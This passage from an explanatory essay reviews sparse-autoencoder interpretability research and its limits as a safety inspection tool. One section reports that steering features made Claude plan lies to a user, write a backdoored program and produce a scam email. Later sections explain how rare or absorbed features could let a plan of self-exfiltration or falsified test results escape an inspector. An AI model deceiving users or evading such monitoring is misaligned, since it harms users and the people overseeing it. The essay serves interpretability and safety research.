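They made this change at every token and ran the remaining layers on x′. The formula starts from the true x rather than the imperfect reconstruction x̂, so that the parts of the activation that the features fail to explain stay unchanged. Otherwise, any change in the output might come from reconstruction error.

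When the researchers set the feature to ten times the highest value they had seen in ordinary text, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, which announced a public demonstration that week, explains that turning the feature up makes the model's responses focus on the bridge. The researchers had interpreted the feature only by looking at what activated it, so its effect on the output tested their interpretation and supported it.

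A factor of ten is a large change, though. Templeton and colleagues found that they usually had to push features beyond their natural range to get interesting results, and that a hundred times the maximum produced gibberish. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that an edited activation may be unlike any the model produces by itself. A successful edit shows what the edit causes, but it takes more evidence to show that the unedited model uses the feature in the same way.

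The bridge feature was also a hand-picked example. But the team compared 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen neurons, and the features were again much easier to interpret on average. Most features in a random sample from the smallest dictionary also did not closely match any single neuron, as 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

### Abstract features and intermediate steps

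A more impressive feature responds to errors in computer code. It fires when a program in Python, C or Scheme misspells the variable "right" as "rihgt", but it doesn't fire on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fires on division by zero and on attempts to add text to a number, so it detects more than typos.

Steering this feature changes how the model handles code. With the feature turned up, Claude predicted an error message for a correct program. With it turned far below zero, Claude predicted the output a faulty program would have given without its bug. With a slightly different prompt, Claude rewrote the program without the bug, though Templeton and colleagues warn that this last result was sensitive to the details of the prompt.

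Another feature responds to functions that perform addition, whatever their names. It fires on a function called "bar" that only calls a second function that adds, but not when the second function multiplies. When the researchers turned the feature up on a program that multiplies 1 by 2, Claude answered 3 and said that the program returns the sum.

Features can also reveal steps that never appear in the text. The researchers asked Claude to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The answer, Sacramento, requires knowing that Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers and that Los Angeles is in California. They switched off each active feature in turn and measured how much less likely "Sacramento" became compared with "Albany". The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers.

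Looking at the most active features would have missed most of these. The California feature ranked 97th by activity on the prompt, and the Lakers feature ranked 70th. The researchers found them quickly using attribution, which estimates how much each feature affects the answer. It multiplies the feature's activity by how fast the answer's score would change if the activations moved slightly in the feature's direction. Calculating all these estimates takes far less computing than switching off thousands of features one by one. In the examples the researchers studied, the estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with the effects of switching features off.

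"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes the Bryant prompt as somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the important features only restated the input or anticipated the output, perhaps because the model did the interesting computation before or after the middle layer. Even for the Bryant prompt, the list of five important features doesn't show how they are connected. They could form a chain from Bryant to the Lakers to California, or several could push the model towards "Sacramento" independently.

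### What the dictionaries added

Before sparse autoencoders, researchers had already found meaningful directions in neural networks and used them to steer models. The usual tool was the linear probe, which needs labelled examples of each concept, so someone has to think of the concept first. Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of computing, but the resulting dictionary contains millions of candidate directions, and a researcher can often find a relevant one with a single well-chosen prompt.

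Templeton and colleagues give a small example of a dictionary revealing a feature that nobody had thought to look for. They told Claude to forget a word, and Claude claimed that it had, although it can't forget a word that is still in the text it is processing. Among the features active just before the reply was one for internal conflicts and dilemmas, which they said they might not have predicted. When they set this feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget it. Turning up a feature for openness and honesty also made Claude answer accurately.

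The researchers also made a limited comparison with the older approach. For several concepts, they took the examples they had used to find the feature and computed a direction from the differences in activations. They could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them, and in most cases steering with the direction failed where steering with the feature had worked. But using so few examples favoured the dictionary, and they did not conclude that it would beat probes trained on larger labelled sets.

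By mid-2024 there was good evidence that a model in public use contained directions for abstract concepts, that many of these directions represented the same concept across languages and in images, and that changing them changed the model's behaviour in the expected ways. Sparse autoencoders found these directions without anyone specifying the concepts in advance. These results answered the concern that the method would work only on toy models.

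### Features for deception, power-seeking and backdoors

Templeton and colleagues also looked for features related to ways AI might do harm. They found features for secrecy, manipulation, biological weapons, scam emails, self-improving AI, "treacherous turns", and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. On paper, this list is very close to what a safety inspector would want to detect.

A feature for backdoors, hidden ways into a computer system, activates on discussions of them and also on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive concealed inside. When the researchers turned it up, Claude wrote a program with a backdoor and named one of the variables "socket_backdoor". Turning up a secrecy feature made Claude plan, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user. Turning up a scam feature made it write an email asking for a million dollars, which it otherwise refused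 to do.

These experiments show that the features can cause the behaviour when forced far above their normal range, but not that Claude was deceiving anyone beforehand. Elhage and colleagues had already expected any model that knows about the world to have features for deception, and Templeton and colleagues stress the difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying".

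The texts that most strongly activate these features support that warning. For the treacherous-turn feature, they include complaints about companies that promise to make the world better, then add advertisements once they dominate the market. For the feature about biding time, they include film dialogue about waiting for the perfect moment for revenge. An inspector who saw either feature activate would learn something about the topic of the text but very little about the model's intentions.

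The same caution applies to features related to the model itself. The researchers asked Claude ordinary questions, such as how it was doing, and looked for features that were active on these but not on a question about the weather. One such feature represents an AI that becomes self-aware, escapes human control and threatens humanity. Its activity is not necessarily alarming, because the model might use the feature when explaining that its developers trained it to be harmless. Researchers would have to trace the feature's effects on later computation to find out how the model is using it.

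Templeton and colleagues wrote that many features could plausibly be useful for safety, but that their work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety". They were more interested in when the features activate, for instance during attempts to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards.

### GPT-4 and the open Gemma dictionaries

In June 2024, OpenAI showed that the method also scaled to its flagship model, GPT-4. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations, using 40 billion tokens. They replaced the penalty on feature activity with TopK, a simple rule that keeps the k most active features on each token and sets the rest to zero. This lets researchers choose the number of active features directly and avoids the shrinkage that the penalty causes. Larger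 autoencoders generally did better on measures of quality, including how well the dictionary recovered features that people expected to find and how few of the model's outputs each feature affected.

The choice of k can greatly affect how many features TopK recovers. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them with k set to 20 and only 23.4% with k set to 50. Researchers have no list of the true features in a real model, so they couldn't check for such a mistake in the same way.

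Google DeepMind adopted a different rule, JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold. If the encoder's result z is above the threshold, the feature's activity is z; otherwise it is zero. Training then charges for the number of active features and takes no account of how active they are:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active features)

The penalty for an active feature is the same at any strength, so it doesn't push the autoencoder to understate that strength. But a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the number of active features unchanged, so the count provides no useful gradient, and researchers train the thresholds with an approximate one.

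Google DeepMind's main contribution was to release its autoencoders publicly. Anthropic did not publish Claude 3 Sonnet's size and kept the model private, so outsiders could not repeat the experiments on it. Anyone can download Google DeepMind's Gemma models, and in 2024 the company released Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 series. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended this to five Gemma 3 models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets.

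Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer, whereas Templeton and colleagues studied only one, and it has separate autoencoders for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Its dictionaries are smaller than Anthropic's. Most have about 16,000 or 256,000 features, but there are also dictionaries of about a million features for the residual stream at four selected layers of each model. McDougall and colleagues also adapted the autoencoders to the chat versions of the models by training them further on the models' own replies to users. Anthropic had trained its three dictionaries only on ordinary text, with no conversations in the format Claude uses.

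The release also includes transcoders, which imitate the computation in an MLP layer and so help researchers trace how one feature leads to another. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced the release in December, it said it hoped researchers would use the tools to audit AI agents and study jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy. For some settings, McDougall and colleagues released several autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point, so anyone can check whether a feature appears in more than one of them.

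## How much of the model the features leave out

The coverage premise is that the features capture everything in the model that could contribute to a catastrophe. A dictionary may lack a feature for a concept the model uses, or its features together may fail to reconstruct part of the model's activity. Researchers may also never have trained a dictionary on the part of the model that matters. Missing concepts are the easiest of these gaps to test for, since anyone can ask the model what it knows and then look for matching features.

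### Concepts without a feature

Templeton and colleagues ran this test on Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each feature, and a human rater judged whether any explanation referred specifically to the concept in the phrase.

Claude could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but even in the largest dictionary, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. London boroughs are not obscure, so the dictionary was probably also missing features for much else that Claude knew.

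The researchers then searched for features representing chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Whether a concept had a feature depended mostly on how often its name occurred in the training text. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not. Larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts, but they grew less than their nominal size suggests because many of their features were "dead", meaning they did not fire once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

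| Features in the dictionary | Share dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4.19 million | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33.55 million | about 65% | about 12 million |

The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live features. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of getting its own feature if its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that is roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to have an even chance of containing a feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

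*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) offers a simple explanation of why sparse autoencoders miss rare concepts. Suppose each concept is either present or absent. When a concept is present, failing to reconstruct it adds 1 to the loss, while representing it with a feature adds λ, the sparsity penalty. Giving a feature to a concept that occurs with frequency p then lowers the average loss by p(1 − λ). Even a perfectly trained dictionary with N features would therefore cover only the N most common concepts.

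Changes to training can prevent most dead features. Gao and colleagues started each feature's encoder weights as a copy of its direction and added a training term that trains dead features to reconstruct the remaining error. Only 7% of their 16 million GPT-4 features were dead, leaving about 15 million live ones, more than Anthropic got from a dictionary twice the size.

Reaching a billion features is much harder. If an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, the amount of training text must grow in proportion to the number of features. Training compute is proportional to the number of features times the amount of text, so going from 12 million live features to a billion, a factor of 83, would multiply the compute by almost 7,000. Gao and colleagues found that the text needed to train autoencoders on GPT-4 grew more slowly, roughly as the number of features to the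 power 0.65. At that rate, compute would grow by a factor of about 1,500, but they expected the trend to break at some point.

Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Claude has. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding them all, and that doing so in every layer would take much more compute than it took to train Claude.

However, a concept without its own feature may still be in the reconstruction. Features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, and the model may represent some of the missing boroughs in a similar way. The 60% figure is therefore weaker evidence of lost information. This is less helpful to an inspector reading a list of features, who would have to know which combinations to look for.

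### Activity that the features fail to rebuild

A more direct test of lost information is to put the reconstruction back into the model and see how much worse it predicts text. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's residual stream at a layer five-sixths of the way through with their largest autoencoder's reconstruction. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

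Researchers more commonly report a score that makes the same autoencoder look almost perfect, at 98.2%. It compares using the reconstruction with setting the activations to zero, which wrecks the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model's loss is normally 2 and rises to 2.18 with the reconstruction and 12 with zeros. The reconstruction avoids 9.82 of the 10 points of added loss, or 98.2%. But loss falls slowly as developers add computing power, so a rise of 0.18 can cancel the gain from a very large increase in computing power.

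The 10% figure is an average over ordinary text and doesn't show which abilities the reconstruction lost. It still weakens the case for certifying a model this way. Powerful models need inspection because they can do things weaker models can't, and GPT-4's features only supported the performance of a considerably weaker model.

Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but perhaps not to zero. Gao and colleagues found that a formula for the error fitted much better if it included a constant that no increase in dictionary size removes. With k features active on each token, their constant for GPT-4 is

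exp(−1.32 − 0.085 · ln k)

For k = 128 this comes to 0.18, so the fitted curve, extrapolated to an infinitely large dictionary, still leaves about 18% of the variance unexplained. One suggested explanation is that some of the activity is unstructured noise, in which case an inspector could safely ignore that part.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what the error contains. If a dictionary has no feature for tax law, the error will contain the tax law direction whenever the text is about tax law, and a linear function of the original activation should predict that part fairly well. Undiscovered features should therefore produce error that a linear function can mostly predict. In the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models they tested, the best linear function explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the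 autoencoder.

The rest, called nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of two Gemma models as the dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude, provided that the number of active features stayed fixed. It shrank a little in some other layers. Larger dictionaries also mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones.

Nobody knows what nonlinear error is, but two further experiments suggest that it contains more than undiscovered features and that the model's performance depends on it. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each kind of error, the one for nonlinear error left more unexplained and its features were harder to interpret, though both differences were only about five percentage points. When they added the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved about as much as the size of that error would suggest.

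Researchers also tried to reduce the error that the features leave. A slower, more thorough method of choosing the active features lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Features from earlier parts of the model did better, predicting up to about 10% of the total error.

### Features that are curves or span several layers

A sparse autoencoder treats each concept as a single direction, but some concepts need more than one. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. The researchers count a feature as truly multi-dimensional if no rotation of its axes splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. A place's latitude and longitude could fail this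 test, since a model might store them as two independent numbers. The weekday circle comes much closer to passing than typical groups of features do. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use their circles for calculations such as working out which day comes a given number of days after another.

The dictionaries partly captured the circle, with several features that pointed to different places on it. The researchers found it by grouping features with similar directions. But an inspector who read those features one at a time would see a few separate facts about weekdays and miss the structure that the model calculates with. The exact shape is still disputed. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) revisits it in Llama-3.1-8B with 6,720 prompts that express uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." Separate spokes would suit a sparse autoencoder better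 than a ring, since each spoke is a direction.

Curved features could also use up the dictionary. Michaud and colleagues showed that an autoencoder can keep lowering its loss on a circle by covering it with dozens of ever narrower features. In their mathematical model, the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the error on a curved concept falls as n^−β when n features cover it. If β is smaller than α, the number of concepts that a dictionary of N features discovers grows only as

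N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, a dictionary ten times larger discovers only about 5.4 times as many concepts. In one simulation, a single very common curved concept took up so many of a dictionary's 100 million features that the dictionary discovered only 3 million concepts.

They don't know whether real dictionaries behave like this. When they used artificial curves that also varied in strength, extra features soon stopped improving the autoencoders. If real curved features also vary in strength, the problem may be small.

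Templeton and colleagues believed that many features are also spread over several layers, because little in training favors keeping a feature in one layer. Applying an autoencoder to the residual stream helps with features spread over earlier layers, but an autoencoder halfway through the model still misses any part of a feature that later layers add. The researchers also expected attention heads to have their own superposition problem, which they had not solved.

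Dictionaries that cover several layers at once are one response, but they need many parameters and a lot of computation. McDougall and colleagues report that the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, because the features at each layer need separate directions for the other layers. The computation grows at the same rate in a straightforward implementation, though they used specialised code to make the growth close to linear. Attribution graphs rely on a dictionary of this kind, and they too contain error nodes for activity that the features don't explain.

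### Parts of the model that nobody examined

The Claude and GPT-4 dictionaries each covered a single layer. Gao and colleagues trained the GPT-4 dictionary on passages of only 64 tokens, or a few sentences. An AI agent that works on a task for hours does most of its computation with far more text than that in its context. Features learned from short passages may still apply to these longer contexts, just as the Claude features worked on images, but someone would have to check.

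Researchers have made more progress on this gap than on the others. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of its models, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides layer-by-layer dictionaries for several of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Some of these Qwen models use a mixture-of-experts design, which runs only part of the network on each token.

Having a dictionary for every layer doesn't make any of the dictionaries complete. If the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet carries over, a concept would have to occur at least once in about 256,000 tokens to have at least a 50% chance of getting its own feature in a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary with 256,000 features.

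### Why dangerous concepts may be the hardest to cover

Dictionaries contain features for lies, coups and bombs, as expected for topics people often write about. A certificate also has to cover much rarer things, which might include the signal that triggers a backdoor, one step in making a particular pathogen, or a model's plan to copy itself from the server it is running on. Some of these may never have appeared in the text used to train the autoencoder.

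The usual measures would barely change if a dictionary lacked these features. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 features are active on each token, all equally strong and at right angles to one another. A feature for a hidden plan is just as strong but fires on only one token in a million, so it contributes about one part in 100 million of the total variance. A dictionary could lack a million features this rare and still explain about 99% of the variance. Even on a token where the plan is active, omitting its feature would leave only about another 1% of the activity unexplained.

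Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem with artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They created 3,200 features, with frequencies from about one in 16 to one in 300,000, and gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three only 7 to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones.

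Autoencoders can also miss features that are no rarer than the rest. When the researchers made all the features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK, a close relative that shares out its active features across a batch of tokens, found 3 out of 3,200. BatchTopK still explained about two-thirds of the variance. On activations from real models, autoencoders with some of their components held at or near random values explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained ones. A high reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features.

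Dangerous concepts arguably don't need features of their own. Templeton and colleagues found that features often respond both to abstract discussion of a subject and to concrete examples of it. Their feature for security vulnerabilities fires on essays about insecure code and on the code itself. They therefore hoped that a dictionary trained on abstract discussion of safety problems would catch specific instances, though they called the evidence very preliminary. If a plot must use common concepts such as secrecy, some common features will probably be active during it. But they will also be active during a great deal of harmless text, so an inspector would need the details the features leave out to tell the plot from the harmless text.

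### Attempts to close the gap

Larger dictionaries find new features. Anthropic's two larger dictionaries, for example, contain a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest one. But a larger dictionary doesn't improve every sparse autoencoder design. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) checks features against concepts that people have labelled in photographs. On bird photographs, TopK matched the labels better as its dictionary grew to 2,048 features, while BatchTopK was best at 512 and then got worse. Features again matched rare concepts poorly. The best match for "purple underparts" retrieved four pictures, none of a bird with purple underparts.

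Building a dictionary for just one subject takes less compute. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with a small sample of text on a subject, searched a large collection for similar passages, and continued training an ordinary autoencoder on those passages. For physics, they expanded 9,200 tokens into 13.9 million. The resulting features covered a much larger share of rare physics terms than those of an autoencoder given extra training on general text.

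Muhamed and colleagues also changed what training rewards. They replaced the average loss over a batch of N examples with

(1/t) · ln[(1/N) · Σᵢ exp(t · Lᵢ)]

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i. When t is large, the examples with the highest losses dominate, so the autoencoder can no longer do well by neglecting a few unusual ones. This improved its ability to detect rare concepts, at some cost in how precisely its features could control them.

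This approach is promising for dangers that people can already describe, such as help with biological weapons. But it needs examples to start from, so it loses much of a general dictionary's ability to reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for.

AI systems can interpret features in bulk, which makes a dictionary with millions of them manageable. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe systems that write an explanation of a feature, test it on new text and revise it when they find a counterexample. Such systems could also repeat the London borough test on thousands of subjects to find many of the dictionary's gaps. But they can't explain a feature that the dictionary doesn't contain, and they can only test for concepts that a person or an AI has named.

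Better designs have raised the reconstruction scores. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares several on Pythia-160M, a small language model, with about 32 features active at a time. The original ReLU design explained 84% of the variance, TopK explained 90%, and MP-SAE explained 96%, with almost no dead features in any of them. But MP-SAE's dictionary contained 874 duplicates, and only 72% of its features were usable. Another design, Matryoshka, trains nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page says this helps detect more useful concepts, but Matryoshka was one of the three designs that recovered only 7 to 9% of the features in the test by Korznikov and colleagues.

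Lamsiyah and colleagues describe Group Bias Adaptation, a method that trains different groups of features to fire at different frequencies. On artificial data, it recovered 100% of the true features when its settings covered the full range of their frequencies, and 3.9% when they did not. In a real model, nobody knows how often the dangerous features occur, so researchers cannot check whether the settings cover the full range.

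## Whether a feature has one stable meaning

Even if a dictionary contained a feature for every dangerous concept, inspectors could still misread it. They see numbered features with short labels, so each feature also needs one stable meaning and a correct label. Training does not reward features for matching human categories, and researchers can now describe quite precisely how the features differ from those categories.

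### Features that split

Feature splitting happens when one feature in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe an example from Bricken and colleagues' work. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing any data as a string of characters. A larger dictionary had three, one for letters in base64 text, one for digits in it, and one for base64 text that encodes ordinary characters.

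Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that track a word's first letter in Google DeepMind's dictionaries for the small model Gemma 2 2B. In one dictionary, words starting with L had two features, one for the capital letter and one for lower case. Anyone who finds both has the whole concept, and for some purposes two features are more useful than one.

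It becomes a problem when nobody knows how many pieces there are. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's production models, completes with the word "during". They then looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, as a true feature for saying "during" would be. There wasn't one. Every feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and the features were less general in larger dictionaries. (These dictionaries were transcoders that span several layers, not sparse autoencoders.)

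This was an informal test of a single word. Ameisen and colleagues also allow that each feature may represent something sensible, such as one kind of context in which people say "during". But saying a particular word is about as concrete as a concept can be, and an inspector who wanted to know whether Haiku was about to say it would have to watch an unknown number of features. There's no obvious reason to expect "about to mislead the user" to be split across fewer features.

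### Features with holes

Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the general feature still looks fine in most examples. It fails to fire in some cases where its concept is present, because a more specific feature fires instead. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the result with a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

Chanin and colleagues examined a feature in Gemma 2 2B that appeared to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.81. The feature didn't fire on the word "short", although the model can spell "short" and a linear probe on the same activations classified it correctly. A feature for the word "short" itself, in its various spellings, fired instead.

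The researchers then checked where the model represented the first letter instead. The "short" feature's direction aligned with the probe's direction for S only about a fifth as much as the main S feature's did. But on the word "short" it was about five times as active as the main feature usually is, so it contributed roughly as much of the S direction as the main feature usually does. Switching it off made the model much worse at naming the first letter. After the researchers removed the feature's S component, switching it off had no significant effect.

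The sparsity penalty explains why training produces such holes. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as perpendicular directions s and t, each of length one, and its activation on the word "short" is s + t. A dictionary with a clean feature for each concept needs one unit of both, for a total activity of 2. But if the second feature points along (s + t)/√2, that feature alone can reconstruct the activation, with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect either way, but the penalty falls from 2λ to about 1.41λ. If the penalty instead counts active features, it falls further, from two features to one.

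The S feature now has to be inactive on "short", and encoder weights of s − t are enough to do this. They give a score of 1 on other words that start with S and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short".

Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss when one concept never occurs without another. They also trained an autoencoder on artificial data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, it recovered all four perfectly. When one concept could occur only together with a second, the feature for the second developed this hole.

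They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. Their measure probably understates it, since it counts only cases where the general feature doesn't activate at all and one other feature clearly takes its place. Absorption was more common in dictionaries with more features and in those with fewer active at a time. This is a problem for the coverage premise, because training a larger dictionary is the obvious way to capture rarer concepts.

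For a safety check, the missed cases matter most. A dictionary might contain a feature for deception and a more specific one for falsified test results. When the model plans to falsify a result, the specific feature may carry the deception direction as well, leaving the deception feature at zero. An inspector who watches only the deception feature would then miss the plan, and watching for longer wouldn't help, because the feature would stay at zero each time the model made that kind of plan.

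The information is still there, and Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against treating an inactive feature as evidence that the information is absent. An inspector who read every active feature might catch the plan from the specific one, depending on its label. Someone who labelled the "short" feature from its examples would write "short" and probably wouldn't mention the letter S.

### How features get their labels

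A language model usually writes the labels. In the typical procedure that Korznikov and colleagues use, software collects up to 15 of the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes a short label describing what they have in common. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then uses the label to classify 100 other passages, 50 that activate the feature to varying degrees and 50 random ones that don't. The label's score is the share it classifies correctly, so guessing scores about 0.5.

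Labels from this kind of procedure can be strange. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) shows a feature that fired most strongly on "Stark" in the names Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The labelling model described it as firing on nouns for "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

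A label written from a feature's strongest examples can also fit those examples and still be wrong about the rest. Ameisen and colleagues note that weak activations are often polysemantic, as one would expect given interference from superposition. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature's label fits its strong activations much better than its weak ones.

The procedure is worse at finding false negatives, where the feature should have fired and didn't. It starts from passages that activate the feature, so those passages don't show where it fails to fire. The random passages are unlikely to show this either. One of them would have to contain the word "short" to reveal the S feature's failure, and even then the label would lose only one point in a hundred.

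A good score overstates how reliable a label's positive predictions would be on ordinary text, because half the test passages activate the feature and hardly any ordinary passages do. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a label is right 90% of the time on both active and inactive passages, and that the feature is active in one passage in a thousand. Among 100,000 passages, the label would correctly identify 90 of the 100 active ones but would also wrongly flag 9,990 inactive ones, so fewer than 1% of its positive predictions would be right.

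Lamsiyah and colleagues rank the evidence for a feature's label. They consider selected activating examples weak evidence, and correct predictions of which new passages will and won't activate the feature moderate evidence. Strong evidence requires difficult negatives, which are passages that resemble the feature's examples but shouldn't activate it, and a description that distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

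Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers below 100. There are only 10,000 such problems, so they could chart each feature's activity on all of them and check their labels against the full results, which is rarely possible. They report that they had made "numerous mistakes" when they labelled these features from ordinary text alone.

In one case, researchers thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to a step in the calculation, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Such a sum always ends in 5, so the text that came next fitted both descriptions. Only a problem like 7 + 8 reveals the difference, because the answer ends in 5 but the feature doesn't fire. The researchers also had trouble telling apart features that estimate a sum's size at different scales.

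Skilled people made these errors while labelling by hand, which they generally found more reliable than their automated pipeline, and they were labelling arithmetic features, where there are exact right answers. Nobody can chart a refusal feature on every possible request, and the researchers asked how much worse the errors must be for "dozens of gradations of refusal features".

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

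If good labels are evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own concepts, a model without concepts should get bad labels. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations, and had Meta's Llama 3.1 70B label and test 100 features from each dictionary.

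In many settings, the labels for the random model scored about as well as those for the trained model. On the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped. Heap and colleagues also gave the trained model a fresh random vector in place of each token, so that no word looked the same twice. Scores then fell to near chance, which shows that the test can give low scores. Bricken and colleagues had found that label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues saw a clearer gap in the smallest Pythia models. The scores seem to become less informative as models grow.

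The labels for a random network's features can be accurate even though there is no learned computation behind them. A random network still turns the word "small" into much the same vector each time, so a feature can respond to that word and earn the label "small". Heap and colleagues found that most features in random networks fire on one or a few specific tokens, while features in trained networks become less tied to particular words in later layers. They therefore don't claim that dictionaries for trained models contain nothing more than those for random networks, only that you can't tell from an average label score whether they do.

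Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised the dictionary. In their main baseline, each feature's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They compared this baseline with ordinary autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B.

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Directions held near random |
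|---|---|---|
| Score of automated labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a topic from single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The editing test tries, for example, to make the model place Paris in Japan while it still believes that Parisians speak French.

These results are striking, but a direction can stay "near random" and still learn a lot. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, it can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its random start and also reach 0.6 with any learned direction at right angles to that start. Stricter baselines did worse. With completely fixed random directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. With fixed random encoder weights, only about 30% of features had labels that scored above 0.7. The tests can therefore detect a bad dictionary but barely distinguish a precise one from a rough one. Korznikov and colleagues call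 their results a critique of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### Whether the benchmarks can rank dictionaries

Researchers usually use SAEBench, the standard set of tests, to show that a new autoencoder is better. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked whether its scores mean what people assume. Chanin ran each test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, tracked the scores as new autoencoders trained, and checked several tests against artificial data for which the right answers are known.

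Two tests failed badly enough that Chanin recommends dropping them. One trains a classifier on biased examples, such as a set in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the features linked to gender. The other switches off the features that matter most for recognising one category, such as a profession, and checks that the model can still recognise the others. When 500 features were switched off, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes a dictionary worse. The second test was also very noisy with 50 features switched off, as scores from repeated runs on one dictionary varied by about 23% of the average.

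The remaining tests were better at telling apart very different dictionaries than similar ones. Chanin trained four versions of one design, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 measures reliably separated the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction, which is weak evidence of what a feature means. The score for automated labels wasn't among the seven. On several measures, a different version scored best for each starting point. A researcher who ran such a test from only one starting point would get a clear ranking that mostly reflected that starting point.

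The most reliable test of features' usefulness uses 113 sets of labelled text, up from five in an older version, so better benchmarks seem quite achievable. For now, researchers have limited ways to tell whether a design change has made features more meaningful.

### Whether a model has one true set of features

Even if every label were correct, the features might be only one way of dividing up what the model represents. Leask and colleagues call a set of units "canonical" if it is unique and complete and its units are atomic, meaning that they don't break down into smaller ones. Checking every feature would be much more convincing if the features were canonical.

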